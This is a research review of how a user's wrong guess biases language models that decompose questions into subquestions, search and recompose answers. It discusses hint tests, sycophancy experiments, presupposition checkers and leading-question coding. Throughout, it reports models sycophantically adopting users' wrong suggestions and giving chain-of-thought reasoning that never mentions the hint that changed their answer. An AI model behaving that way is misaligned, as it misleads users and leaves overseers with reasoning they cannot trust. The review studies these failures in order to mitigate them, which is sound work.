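The shift in Luna's searches has an explanation other than bias. With the wrong guess, the share of its queries containing the wrong author's name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool ranked documents by matching words, so these queries mostly returned documents that mentioned that name. The two sides also used different vocabularies, which probably strengthened the effect.

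The user had asked the model to check the name, so searching for it was reasonable. The same query could serve to confirm the guess or to test it, and Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't tell which from their data. In the Mill Street case, a search for "cycle lane Mill Street sales" would turn up articles about the cycle lane whatever its purpose, and the model would still be less likely to find out about the supermarket.

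Leading subquestions matter mainly when the answerer searches for documents. An answerer working from a fixed set of facts could answer "Did the cycle lane cause the fall in sales?" fairly, since mentioning the lane wouldn't hide any of those facts from it.

#### The model's own guess

Xiao and Yu also told models to state their own initial hypothesis before searching. This had much less effect than a user's guess. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and they could distinguish only GLM-5's 9.5-point improvement from chance.

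That is mildly reassuring, since the favoured answer is the decomposer's own. But the authors were fictional, so a model could hardly have guessed one of their names. Its hypothesis would have been vague or wrong, and would rarely have pointed towards either set of documents. A model trained on a lot of text about cycle lanes and local shops could have a much more definite expectation about Mill Street.

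A user's guess may also influence the model because of its source, since the model may treat it as reliable or tend to agree with users. Correct guesses from users raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so agreeing with the user sometimes helps a lot. These results don't show how a model treats its own opinion.

#### Early results and dead ends

Many decomposers write new subquestions after reading the first replies, so which replies come first might affect what they ask next. Xiao and Yu tested this by swapping two results on the first page of a search. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models adopted that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model when they supplied all the evidence in full at the start. A recomposer gets all the pairs at once, so it may be less vulnerable to their order than a decomposer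 that reads them one by one.

In a third experiment, models continued from a record of ten unsuccessful searches. Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to change their approach after these than after ten neutral searches of similar length. The difference was 4 to 17 points for seven of them and 64 points for Qwen3-Next. Describing the searches as the model's own work or someone else's made no detectable difference. If a decomposer's first few subquestions are all about the cycle lane, it may stay on that subject partly because those subquestions fill its context.

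### Telling models to look for the opposite

One remedy is to ask the model for evidence against the answer it favours. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to pick a property of the last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. The second was to find two rules, "DAX" and "MED", where MED covered everything that broke the original rule. A test that broke the original rule then counted as an example of MED instead of a failure.

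These instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the instruction about opposites but fell to 13% with the one about two rules.

Training can make some of the improvement last. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on tests it had written while following the instruction about opposites. The model then did better without the instruction, including on a different puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. On that puzzle, though, the instruction still worked better than the training. On one set of competition maths problems, the model solved 60%, up from 33%, when the researchers told it that its answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times. The 32B model's gains on maths were too small to distinguish from chance.

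Xiao and Yu added one of two instructions to the runs that included a wrong guess from the user. The first was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis, and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen. The table shows how much each instruction changed accuracy, in percentage points, next to the loss the wrong guess had caused.

| Model | Lost to the wrong guess | Change when told to search for opposing evidence | Change when told to read both sides |
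|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling a model to search for opposing evidence worked better than telling it to read both sides, probably because Luna and Sol often hadn't seen any document for the correct author. The instruction to read both sides might then apply to only one candidate. A decomposer told to "cover both sides" could have the same problem if it has generated only one explanation.

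GLM-5 and MiniMax are harder to explain. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening opposing documents only 1.5 points more often, so the instruction must have changed mainly how the model used what it read. MiniMax opened them 7 points more often and got worse. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory and ran them on only six of the models.

Luna's and Sol's gains are the most likely of these to carry over to decomposition, because Luna and Sol also found more of the opposing evidence. An instruction to the decomposer can change the subquestions but not how a separate recomposer reads the answers.

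### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published test of whether a decomposer's expected answer affects the subquestions it writes for isolated answerers. In the guessing games, models chose tests but couldn't slant the wording. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, the model that wrote the queries also read the results and gave the answer, and it could see the user's guess throughout. Search queries of a few keywords rarely presuppose anything, unlike a question such as "How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the cycle lane?"

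Testing the effect of a user's hint would not be hard. A researcher could switch the hint from the lane to the supermarket, as suggested earlier, and collect 100 lists of subquestions for each hint and 100 with no hint. Raters who didn't know which hint, if any, the decomposer had seen would record the topics each list covered, any disputed presuppositions, and which answer each subquestion seemed likely to support. An answerer could then reply to every subquestion from a fixed file of facts, so that differences in the answers wouldn't come from different search results.

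The decomposer's own expectation is harder to study because a researcher can't assign it at random. If a model has good reason to suspect the cycle lane, it should ask more about it. The researcher could have the model give an answer before it decomposes the question, then compare the lists of subquestions from runs with different answers, but whatever caused the answers to differ might also have affected the subquestions.

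One way round this would be to push the model's activations, as Cox and colleagues did. The researcher could push the model towards "the lane did it" only while it was writing subquestions, and compare the result with an equally large push in an unrelated direction. This may not work well in practice, because even the unrelated pushes changed a fair number of answers in small models, and neither kind of push changed many in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried.

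## What answering each subquestion separately does and does not fix

Factored decomposition answers each subquestion in a separate context, which keeps a user's guess away from the answerers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave a model wrong suggestions and compared isolated answerers with methods that keep everything in one context. Isolation more than halved the harm from the suggestions. Their results don't show what caused the remaining harm, and leading subquestions are only one possible explanation.

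### The hint test

The test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). A researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that the model is unlikely to mention in its reasoning. If the hint makes the model less accurate and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer.

Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right without the hint and 60 with it. Its reasoning would contain an argument for each wrong answer, but no sign that a hint had prompted any of them. The test requires both the drop in accuracy and the lack of any mention of the hint, because a model that writes "I'll go with your suggestion" may be wrong, but its reasoning shows the hint's influence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no mention of the hints in the samples of reasoning they read. The test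 can still miss some effects, because a hint can distort the reasoning without changing the final answer.

In the main hint, the user named a wrong option and added that they were "curious to hear what you think". In the other hint, the correct option in the worked examples was always A. The tests of this second hint left out questions whose correct answer was A, since the pattern would have helped the model there.

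### What isolation changed

The researchers took 300 questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require the model to combine several facts, and the versions used here offered only two answer options. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table shows average accuracy with and without the user's wrong suggestion.

| Method | Accuracy without the suggestion | Points lost | Accuracy with the suggestion |
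|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | 16.6 | 63.1% |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 | 64.7% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 29.1 | 56.5% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 9.2 | 72.6% |

Factored decomposition lost far less accuracy than the other methods. Chain-of-thought decomposition lost the most, although the researchers had thought its format might help. When the model wrote subquestions in the same context as the suggestion, it was less accurate than when it answered with no reasoning.

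The losses behind the average differ greatly between datasets, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues also published the losses for each one. Two of their chart labels for chain-of-thought decomposition contradict others in the same chart, and the table uses the values that fit the overall average.

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
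| HotpotQA (two options) | 19.0 | 33.3 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA (two options) | 36.7 | 40.7 | 11.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 14.7 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 15.0 | 26.3 | 11.7 |

Most of the advantage of answering subquestions separately over ordinary reasoning comes from the two-option questions. On TruthfulQA, the gap is only 3.3 points, which could easily be chance with 300 questions. The researchers warn that the two-option format probably skewed the results, because every wrong answer is then the one the user suggested. Answering separately may therefore help less than the average implies when a question has several plausible answers, as in the Mill Street case.

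The pattern of A answers had little effect on any method that used reasoning, so answering each subquestion separately had almost nothing to fix. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points, chain-of-thought decomposition lost 2.8, and factored decomposition gained 2.1, which the researchers attribute to noise.

### The price in accuracy

Without a hint, factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. On OpenBookQA, it even did worse than answering without reasoning, at 85.7% against 88.0%. Whether the protection is worth this price depends on how often users suggest wrong answers. If a share $f$ of questions come with a wrong suggestion and the rest come with none, the two methods are equally accurate when

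$$86.0 - 21.3f = 81.8 - 9.2f,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.35$. On accuracy alone, this model would have done better with ordinary reasoning unless more than a third of its questions came with a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions would probably raise that threshold, because a method that follows users more closely also gains more when they are right.

Apart from accuracy, another reason to use factored decomposition is that the final answer depended more on the stated reasoning in two tests. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the final answer's sensitivity score was 20.5 under factored decomposition, compared with 10.8 for chain of thought and 11.7 for chain-of-thought decomposition. When they put a mistake into one step and had the model continue from there, the final answer changed in 33.6% of cases under factored decomposition, compared with 9.6% for chain of thought and 28.7%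 for chain-of-thought decomposition.

Answering each subquestion separately makes the list of subquestions and answers a better record of why the model answered as it did. Part of this effect presumably comes from telling the model to rely on that list. A biased list will therefore also influence the answer more.

### Where the remaining 9.2 points could come from

Even if the answerers never see the user's guess about Mill Street, the guess could still bias the choice or wording of the subquestions. It could also bias the final answer, because the recomposer might read the user's remark and blame the lane despite receiving true answers to all six fair subquestions.

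That last route exists only if the recomposer's prompt included the suggestion, and the researchers don't state whether it did. They write that they added the suggestion to the user's message. Their recomposition template has places for the main question, the options, and the subquestions with their answers, but none for a suggestion. The decomposition template has no place for one either, yet at least one of the two prompts must have included it for the test to mean anything. The worked examples and appendices don't show whether the recomposer received it. The researchers do warn that the recomposer could "still ignore subquestions and subanswers that do not fit its biases", so they evidently thought bias was possible at that stage.

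If only the decomposer saw the user's suggestion, any bias it caused passed through the subquestions, and the 9.2 points are the most direct evidence available that a user's guess can bias a decomposition. If the recomposer saw it too, the bias could have entered during recomposition, and the subquestions may have been fair.

How much credit isolated answering deserves also depends on whether the recomposer saw the suggestion. Factored decomposition lost 19.9 fewer points than chain-of-thought decomposition, which uses the same question-and-answer format but keeps the suggestion in view when the model gives its final answer. If the factored method's recomposer never saw the suggestion, part of the improvement came from hiding it at that final step, not from answering the subquestions separately.

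#### Recomposition

There is some reason to suspect the recomposer. The researchers judged that more than two thirds of the corrupted reasoning samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the final answer. If that share also holds for factored decomposition, the recomposer kept its original answer in at least half of those cases, despite the instruction to defer. The researchers also noticed that the replies sometimes supported more than one option, in which case a user's suggestion could easily sway the choice.

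In a more recent experiment, a model was more likely to accept an isolated reply when it favoured the user. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both parties' accounts of 60 disputes, with a label showing which party was the user. Each model then received a verdict from a fresh copy of itself that had read the same accounts without knowing which party was the user. GPT-4.1 agreed with the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The Qwen model's results differed in the same direction.

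The copy is much like an answerer, and the model that reads its verdict is like a recomposer that has seen the hint. The gap of seven percentage points is modest, and the copy's verdict still reduced both models' bias much more than any instruction did. But the copy answered the whole question. A recomposer that has to weigh six partial answers can more easily favour the user's view without openly contradicting any of them.

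#### Wording and choice

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no mention of the suggestion in the samples they read, so the decomposer probably wasn't writing subquestions such as "Is the user right that the answer is B?" It could still have slanted the wording of its subquestions without mentioning the user.

In another of their experiments, the decomposer did try to use the user's opinions. Users introduced themselves and their views, then asked about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored those views should have disagreed with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with chain of thought and 14.7% with factored decomposition. This difference isn't clear evidence that isolation helps, because the model was openly reasoning about what the user would want to hear. The researchers concluded that factored decomposition did better probably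 because the model worded its subquestions too badly to work out the user's views. A more capable decomposer might not make that mistake.

Models also leak information when they try to withhold it. In a separate test, Christian and Mazor told models to ignore a person's race and gender when making decisions such as loans and promotions, and allowed them to consult a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its messages to the copy, but about a third of those messages contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of the Qwen model's. A decomposer has even less to keep it from leaking the user's guess, because its instructions don't normally tell it to conceal that guess.

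Many of the 2023 questions left the decomposer little choice of subquestions. One asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and the obvious subquestions are when each band formed, whichever answer the user suggests. For questions with several options, the model often wrote a subquestion about each option, as its worked examples had done, which makes it harder to leave out the correct one. The Mill Street example leaves the decomposer far more choice, so a hint could have a larger effect there than on these datasets.

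### Showing the hint to one stage at a time

A researcher could separate the three routes by controlling which stage sees the hint and never showing it to the answerers. The decomposer both chooses and words the subquestions, so the experiment has to split these tasks between two runs of the model. One run lists topics in a few neutral words, such as "sales on similar streets", and the other turns each topic into a subquestion. Someone who hasn't seen the hint should check the topics for slant, because the first run could otherwise pass loaded wording to the second.

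| Condition | Chooses topics with the hint | Words subquestions with the hint | Recomposes with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | No |
| Choice | Yes | No | No |
| Wording | No | Yes | No |
| Recomposition | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If $\Delta$ is the accuracy lost in each condition compared with the baseline, then

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \Delta_{\text{choice}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}} + \Delta_{\text{recomposition}} + I,$$

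where $I$ is whatever the three separate losses don't account for. It could be large. A recomposer might follow the user only when the replies are ambiguous, and a decomposer that has seen the hint might produce ambiguous replies more often. Each fault would then look minor when tested alone. Further conditions with the hint at two stages would show which combination was responsible.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a hint biased the answer, because any distracting remark might make a decomposer work less well without pushing it towards a particular answer. The researcher should therefore also count how often the final answer matches the suggestion. With four options, mistakes unrelated to the hint would land on the suggested wrong answer about a third of the time. If a much higher share of mistakes landed there, that would mean the hint was biasing the answer.

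The experiment would need a fairly large set of questions, because each route would account for only about three points if the 9.2 points split evenly. If 15% of questions change from right to wrong or back between two conditions, a set of 1,200 would let the researcher measure each loss to within about 2.2 points either way, which is just enough to detect a three-point effect. Running the original procedure alongside these conditions would also be worthwhile, since listing topics first might change what the decomposer asks.

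The search experiments by Xiao and Yu came closest to this, but a single agent did every step and could see the user's guess, so an early failure could hide a later one. For example, when GPT-5.6 Luna found no document that supported the correct answer, we can't tell from the results how well it would have resisted the guess if it had found one. Researchers could find this out by showing the hint only to the recomposer.

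A developer can hide a bare guess from the recomposer without waiting for the results, because the recomposer doesn't need it. Hiding it from the decomposer is sensible too, but harder when the user's message mixes opinion with evidence. For example, "I think it was the lane, because my customers with vans have stopped coming" contains a fact that the decomposer should have.

### What isolation blocks

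Isolation reliably stops an answerer from changing its reply to fit a remark it never sees. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 101 cases in which a small reasoning model saw a user's wrong suggestion and agreed with it, and classified the sentences that did most to lead the model to agree. In 41%, the model constructed a plausible but incorrect argument. In 22%, it treated the suggestion as something its answer had to satisfy. An isolated answerer can still make up a bad argument for other reasons.

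Telling a model to ignore what it has read is a poor substitute for answering each subquestion separately. Christian and Mazor asked both of their models to answer as though they didn't know a person's race or gender. This moved the answers further from the ones the models gave when they weren't given that information. In the disputes, telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party over the user.

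A fresh context doesn't remove the model's own opinions, however. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's prior beliefs affect the reasoning it writes. If the same model decomposes the question and answers the subquestions, and it learned in training to believe that cycle lanes are bad for shops, it will have that belief in both runs. The hint test can't detect this, because it compares answers with and without a user's suggestion, and the model's own belief is present in both. Using a different model to answer the subquestions might help, but models trained on similar text may well share the belief.

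### What an isolated answerer can't object to

An answerer that sees only "Do shopkeepers on Mill Street report losing customers who used to drive there?" can give a true reply, but it can't bring up the supermarket that opened nearby, because it hasn't been shown the main question of why sales fell. It may be able to reject a false premise in its own subquestion, but it can't point out that the decomposer is handling the main question unfairly.

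A model that answers every subquestion in one context can notice that one is missing. After answering the one about the shopkeepers, it could add a subquestion about other causes, although the 2023 results suggest that it often won't when the user has already suggested an answer. In factored decomposition, only the decomposer, which is the stage most likely to have caused the problem, can do this.

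One compromise is to show the answerer the main question without the user's guess, and let it return a short comment with its answer. In the Mill Street example, it could then mention the supermarket. This gives up some protection, because the main question names the cycle lane and the answerer might start favouring an answer of its own. The recomposer would also need to be told that it can act on the comments, because an instruction to defer to the subquestions and answers doesn't cover them.

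Isolation also causes simpler failures. Christian and Mazor's models sometimes sent a fresh copy the facts of a case but left out the question, even though the copy could not read the earlier conversation. These mistakes are easier to notice than a missing consideration because the reply is obviously useless.

### Newer models and current agents

No one seems to have published a rerun of the factored decomposition experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have repeated the hint test on newer models, but with ordinary reasoning, and the results vary widely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, well below the rates that Young found. Young also describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than models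 without reasoning training, though that study tested only users' suggestions on a single exam.

It's hard to predict what a rerun with newer models would find. Some recent models resist a user's wrong guess even in a single context, as three Claude models did in Xiao and Yu's search experiments, so answering subquestions separately may help them less. Newer models can presumably also write clearer self-contained subquestions, which should reduce the loss of accuracy, but the same skill would let a decomposer pass on a user's view more effectively.

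Many current agents separate their contexts. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let a main agent assign tasks to sub-agents, each with its own isolated context. This is mainly to keep long tasks manageable, and the main agent still selects what each sub-agent reads. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the link between the two as essentially a prompt, so whether the task is described correctly depends on the main agent's wording. The main agent gets back only the result, not the sub-agent's reasoning, so it may miss any uncertainty expressed in that reasoning.

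The main agent can also send background notes with a question. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system in which a sub-agent can't read the main agent's conversation but can receive notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false. Notes like these prevent wasted work, but in the Mill Street example, a note that "the cycle lane is the suspected cause" would put the user's guess back into the answerer's context.

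PANINI-DR, the research agent built by Turali and colleagues, gives up some isolation by sharing its plan and findings with its researchers. In return, a researcher that needs a fact missing from the plan can stop, suggest another subquestion and explain why it matters, and the system can revise the plan. Factored decomposition doesn't let an answerer object this way. But the option is for facts that a researcher needs to answer its own subquestion. A researcher asked whether shopkeepers have lost customers can answer without mentioning the supermarket, so it would have no reason to suggest a subquestion about the supermarket.

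## Checking the wording of single subquestions

An isolated answerer sees too little to object to most bad subquestions, so a developer may want a person or a separate run of a model to check each one before the answerer receives it. Models can do this cheaply, but published evidence suggests they also object to many good subquestions.

### Turning assumptions into questions

Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested a method that removes a presupposition without deciding whether it is true. A model splits a claim into questions. Given a second prompt, it rewrites each one as simpler questions meant to contain no presuppositions. For example, it split the question about the 1928 Oscar into three, starting with whether there was an Oscar that year. A reasoning model then reads the claim, the evidence and the questions, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

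The table gives results for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 5,073 biomedical claims (BioNLI) and 358 claims from Wikipedia (WiCE). Each score is the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported ones. SG1, SG2 and MiniCheck are three versions of the final instructions.

| Claims | Instructions | No questions | With questions | Presuppositions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
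| BioNLI | SG1 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| BioNLI | SG2 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| BioNLI | MiniCheck | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| WiCE | SG1 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WiCE | SG2 | 76.4 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 |

Splitting the claim into questions brought most of the improvement, up to 4.8 points. Removing presuppositions added about a point at most, and it lowered the score by 1.8 points on WiCE with the SG1 instructions. This drop, reported in the paper's own table, contradicts its description of the benefit as consistent across all settings.

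The method did better with OpenAI's o4-mini on a sample of 300 BioNLI claims, where removing presuppositions added 1.3 to 3.5 points, or only about four to ten claims. The same model gained almost nothing on WiCE. On FEVER, a set of very short claims, removing presuppositions changed two other models' scores by less than half a point, usually downwards.

In all these tests, the reasoning model used the questions as a checklist while it read the evidence. In factored decomposition, a separate answerer replies to each question. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also tested adding an answering step, again with o4-mini on the 300 claims. The step lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, but with it in place, removing presuppositions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points under all three sets of instructions. This last result is the most relevant to decomposition and deserves a larger test.

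The rewriting was less thorough than its name suggests. Roy Dipta and Ferraro didn't check the rewritten questions by hand, and both full examples they print keep every original question word for word among the new ones. In one example, five questions about a disease became 20, including "Does DM exist?" The reasoning model skipped some of the 20 and wrongly rejected the claim.

A model that reads the whole list can at least detect that one question depends on another. A model that answers each question in isolation would receive the original loaded question with nothing to correct it, or a fragment such as "If yes, what is reflected in them?" A developer who wants to use this method in factored decomposition would therefore need to delete the original questions and wait to send each dependent question until the earlier one has been answered.

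Roy Dipta and Ferraro's coverage score, 89% with o4-mini and 87% with QwQ-32B, can't detect loaded wording either. They told the judging model to count a part of a claim as covered if answering the questions would verify it, so a question that presupposes something false could still count toward coverage.

Rewriting also works poorly when a subquestion presupposes the favoured answer. "How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the cycle lane?" becomes "Has Mill Street lost trade?", "If so, did the cycle lane cause any of the loss?" and "If it did, how much?" The second is nearly the user's original question, and an isolated answerer has little evidence to answer it. The decomposer would do better to replace it with subquestions about evidence, such as when sales began to fall.

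### Testing whether an assumption is true

A reviewer could instead extract each presupposition and look up whether it is true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested how well models do the second step by asking them whether presuppositions from two sets of questions were true or false. One set, Cancer-Myth, contains questions about cancer that a language model generated from common myths and physicians then checked. The other, SynQA2, contains questions generated from a database, such as one about the year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

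With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false presuppositions in Cancer-Myth but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On SynQA2, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. Small models were often worse. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 8 of 116 true presuppositions when given all the available passages on cancer. Reasoning before answering didn't help Gemini, and its acceptance of true presuppositions about cancer fell from 31% to 21%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't verify, so a high score on false presuppositions partly reflects a tendency to answer "false".

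#### How many flags would be right

When false presuppositions are rare, a reviewer that rejects many true ones will be wrong in most of its flags. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a false presupposition in about 13%. If a reviewer checked 1,000 such questions with one presupposition each, 130 would be faulty and 870 sound. At the Cancer-Myth rates, it would flag 125 faulty questions and 600 sound ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. At the SynQA2 rates, it would flag 122 faulty questions and 206 sound ones, and 37% would be correct.

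In general, if $p$ is the share of questions that are faulty, $h$ the share of faulty questions that the reviewer flags and $f$ the share of sound questions that it flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Real questions often have several presuppositions, and the reviewer can raise a false alarm on each one. If every question had three presuppositions, and one of them was false in each faulty question, the SynQA2 figure would fall from 37% to about 21%, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent.

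A biased decomposer might write many more faulty questions than ordinary users do, and the flags would then be right more often.

| Share of subquestions that are faulty | Flags that are right, Cancer-Myth rates | Flags that are right, SynQA2 rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 17% |
| 13% | 17% | 37% |
| 30% | 37% | 63% |
| 50% | 58% | 80% |

At the Cancer-Myth rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 42% of the subquestions are faulty. At the SynQA2 rates, the threshold is 20%. These figures may overstate the reviewer's accuracy, because a biased decomposer's false presuppositions would tend to be ones that the model rates as plausible, and a reviewer built on the same model might accept them. If the reviewer caught only 60% of them, the 63% in the table would drop to 52%.

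Even when individual flags are unreliable, the share of subquestions flagged can show whether faults have become more common. At the SynQA2 rates, a reviewer would flag 33% of subquestions if 13% were faulty and 45% if 30% were. A developer could give the decomposer a hint in some runs but not others and compare how often the reviewer flags subquestions. The reviewer's tendency to flag sound subquestions should affect both sets of runs about equally, so a clearly higher rate with the hint would suggest that the hint had made the wording worse.

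#### Whether the check improves the answers

Wang and colleagues also ran the whole process, in which the model extracted the presuppositions itself, checked them and then answered the question. The table compares this with asking Gemini 3 Flash the question directly, with web search in both cases. (QA)2 consists of real search queries. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of three human annotators.

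| Questions | False premises corrected, without and with the check | Sound questions challenged, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 30% → 67% | 0% → 37% |
| SynQA2 | 89% → 93% | 9% → 23% |
| (QA)2 | 84% → 89% | About 0% → 8% |

On the search queries, the model already corrected most false premises without being told to look for them. If 13% of queries were faulty, about 62% of the challenges it made when told to check would be right, well above the 17% and 37% reported earlier. But in every hundred queries, the check would fix fewer than one extra and spoil about seven. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% rate, asking the question directly performed best.

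Checking subquestions may still be worthwhile despite false alarms, because they can do much less harm in decomposition than in answering users. A user who asks a sound question and gets a correction has received a bad answer. If a reviewer wrongly objects to the subquestion "Who is LeBron James's wife?", the decomposer can first ask whether he is married, which takes one more reply.

The harm is much greater if the decomposer deletes flagged subquestions. At the SynQA2 rates, the chance that the reviewer would pass all six fair Mill Street subquestions is only 20%, even if each has just one presupposition. Deleting the flagged ones could easily leave a one-sided set, and a biased decomposer could use the flags to justify dropping subquestions it predicts will count against the user. The recomposer shouldn't receive the reviewer's verdicts as facts either, since many of the rejected presuppositions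 would be true.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that using the answerer's own confidence to detect bad questions, instead of taking this extra step, doesn't work well. In five small and medium-sized models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones but barely separated wrong answers to good questions from answers to questions that had no answer. The same pattern appeared with real users' questions that contained false presuppositions.

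The reviewer may be able to identify leading subquestions without looking anything up, by comparing each presupposition with the points that the main question leaves open. The user wants to know whether the cycle lane reduced trade, so no subquestion should assume that it did before a reply has established it, even if it later turns out to be true. A fact-checker would have to answer the main question to judge that presupposition. Comparing presuppositions with the open points should also raise fewer false alarms about background facts, though the reviewer must extract the presuppositions correctly.

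### Asking again in other words

A reviewer can also reverse the wording of a subquestion, as in the SWAY test. The reviewer sends the original, a neutral version and one that leans the opposite way to fresh answerers, then compares the replies. The reviewer should write the new versions itself, because a biased decomposer might write a weak version of the opposite side.

The opposite version of "How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the cycle lane?" is "How much trade has Mill Street gained because of the cycle lane?" A neutral version is "What effect, if any, has the cycle lane had on Mill Street's trade?" If the answerer gives an amount for both the loss and the gain, it has accepted conflicting premises, and the recomposer shouldn't rely on either reply.

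One reply to each version is rarely enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an answerer says "yes" 70% of the time to one wording and 50% of the time to the opposite wording, and "yes" supports the same view in both. A single pair of replies would disagree half the time. If the wording made no difference and the answerer said "yes" 60% of the time to both, a single pair would still disagree 48% of the time. A reviewer would need roughly 100 replies to each wording to detect the 20-point shift reliably. If the developer has access to the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", reading them directly would take much less computation.

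This check can't detect a false assumption that the model makes however the question is worded. A model that always assumes cycle lanes hurt shops would give an amount when asked about the loss, deny any gain when asked about one, and blame the lane when asked the neutral question. These replies would be consistent but might all be wrong. The neutral reply also isn't a reliable standard of truth, since a model can answer a neutral question incorrectly.

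The check can also make a fair question look bad. "When did sales on Mill Street begin to fall?" is fair because nobody disputes the fall. But a gullible answerer might also give a date if asked the opposite, when sales began to rise. The problem is then the answerer, and rewriting the original question wouldn't fix it.

### How well trained coders agree

People who interview children about suspected abuse have good reason to avoid leading questions, and researchers have spent decades sorting these interviewers' questions into types. Researchers who run other kinds of interviews also have rules against leading questions. Results from this research give some idea of how consistently a reviewer could apply a written definition of a leading question.

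*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, using interviews conducted by AI. Its definition of a leading question covers any question that suggests an expected answer, embeds an assumption or otherwise steers the person. Three experts in qualitative research and Gemini 3.1 Pro applied this definition to the interviewers' questions in 100 excerpts. The model agreed with the experts' median label about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

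Most studies of forensic interviewing sort questions into several types at once. The coding scheme in *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* has a category for leading questions, with the example "I wonder what made his hands all wet?" In *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback*, a trained student and the original coders gave the same code to only 74% of 1,475 questions.

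Programs can do some of this sorting. In *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony*, Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon (2025) trained a language model on about 300,000 utterances from real interviews and trials. It learned to separate broad invitations to talk, "wh-" questions, questions that offer options, and remarks that aren't questions. The program in *Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback* groups leading questions with yes/no and forced-choice ones. The program in *AI avatar tells you what happened* sorts questions into recommended and not recommended.

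The table gives agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first two rows use Krippendorff's alpha, and the rest use Cohen's kappa, a slightly different measure.

| Comparison | What they sorted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | Leading or not | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the experts | Leading or not | 0.70 |
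| Forensic coders with one another | Types, including leading | 0.85 |
| Student with the original coders | Types | 0.63 |
| Szojka and colleagues' program with coders | Types, with no leading category | 0.93 |
| Chatbot training program with coders | Types, with leading grouped under closed | 0.80 |
| Early avatar program with coders | Recommended or not | 0.49 |

Szojka and colleagues describe another program that agreed with human coders on 87% of questions but had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.55. Most of its training questions were open-ended, so calling nearly everything open-ended would have produced high raw agreement. The program missed about a third of the closed questions.

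The best program identifies the grammatical form of a question, which is easier than telling whether the question is leading. When Szojka and colleagues had people recheck the cases where their program and the original coders disagreed, the new labels matched the program's 59% of the time and the original coders' 38%. But they didn't try to identify suggestive questions, which they say can't be identified by form alone. For example, "How did he touch you?" is an open question, but it is suggestive if the child hasn't mentioned any touching.

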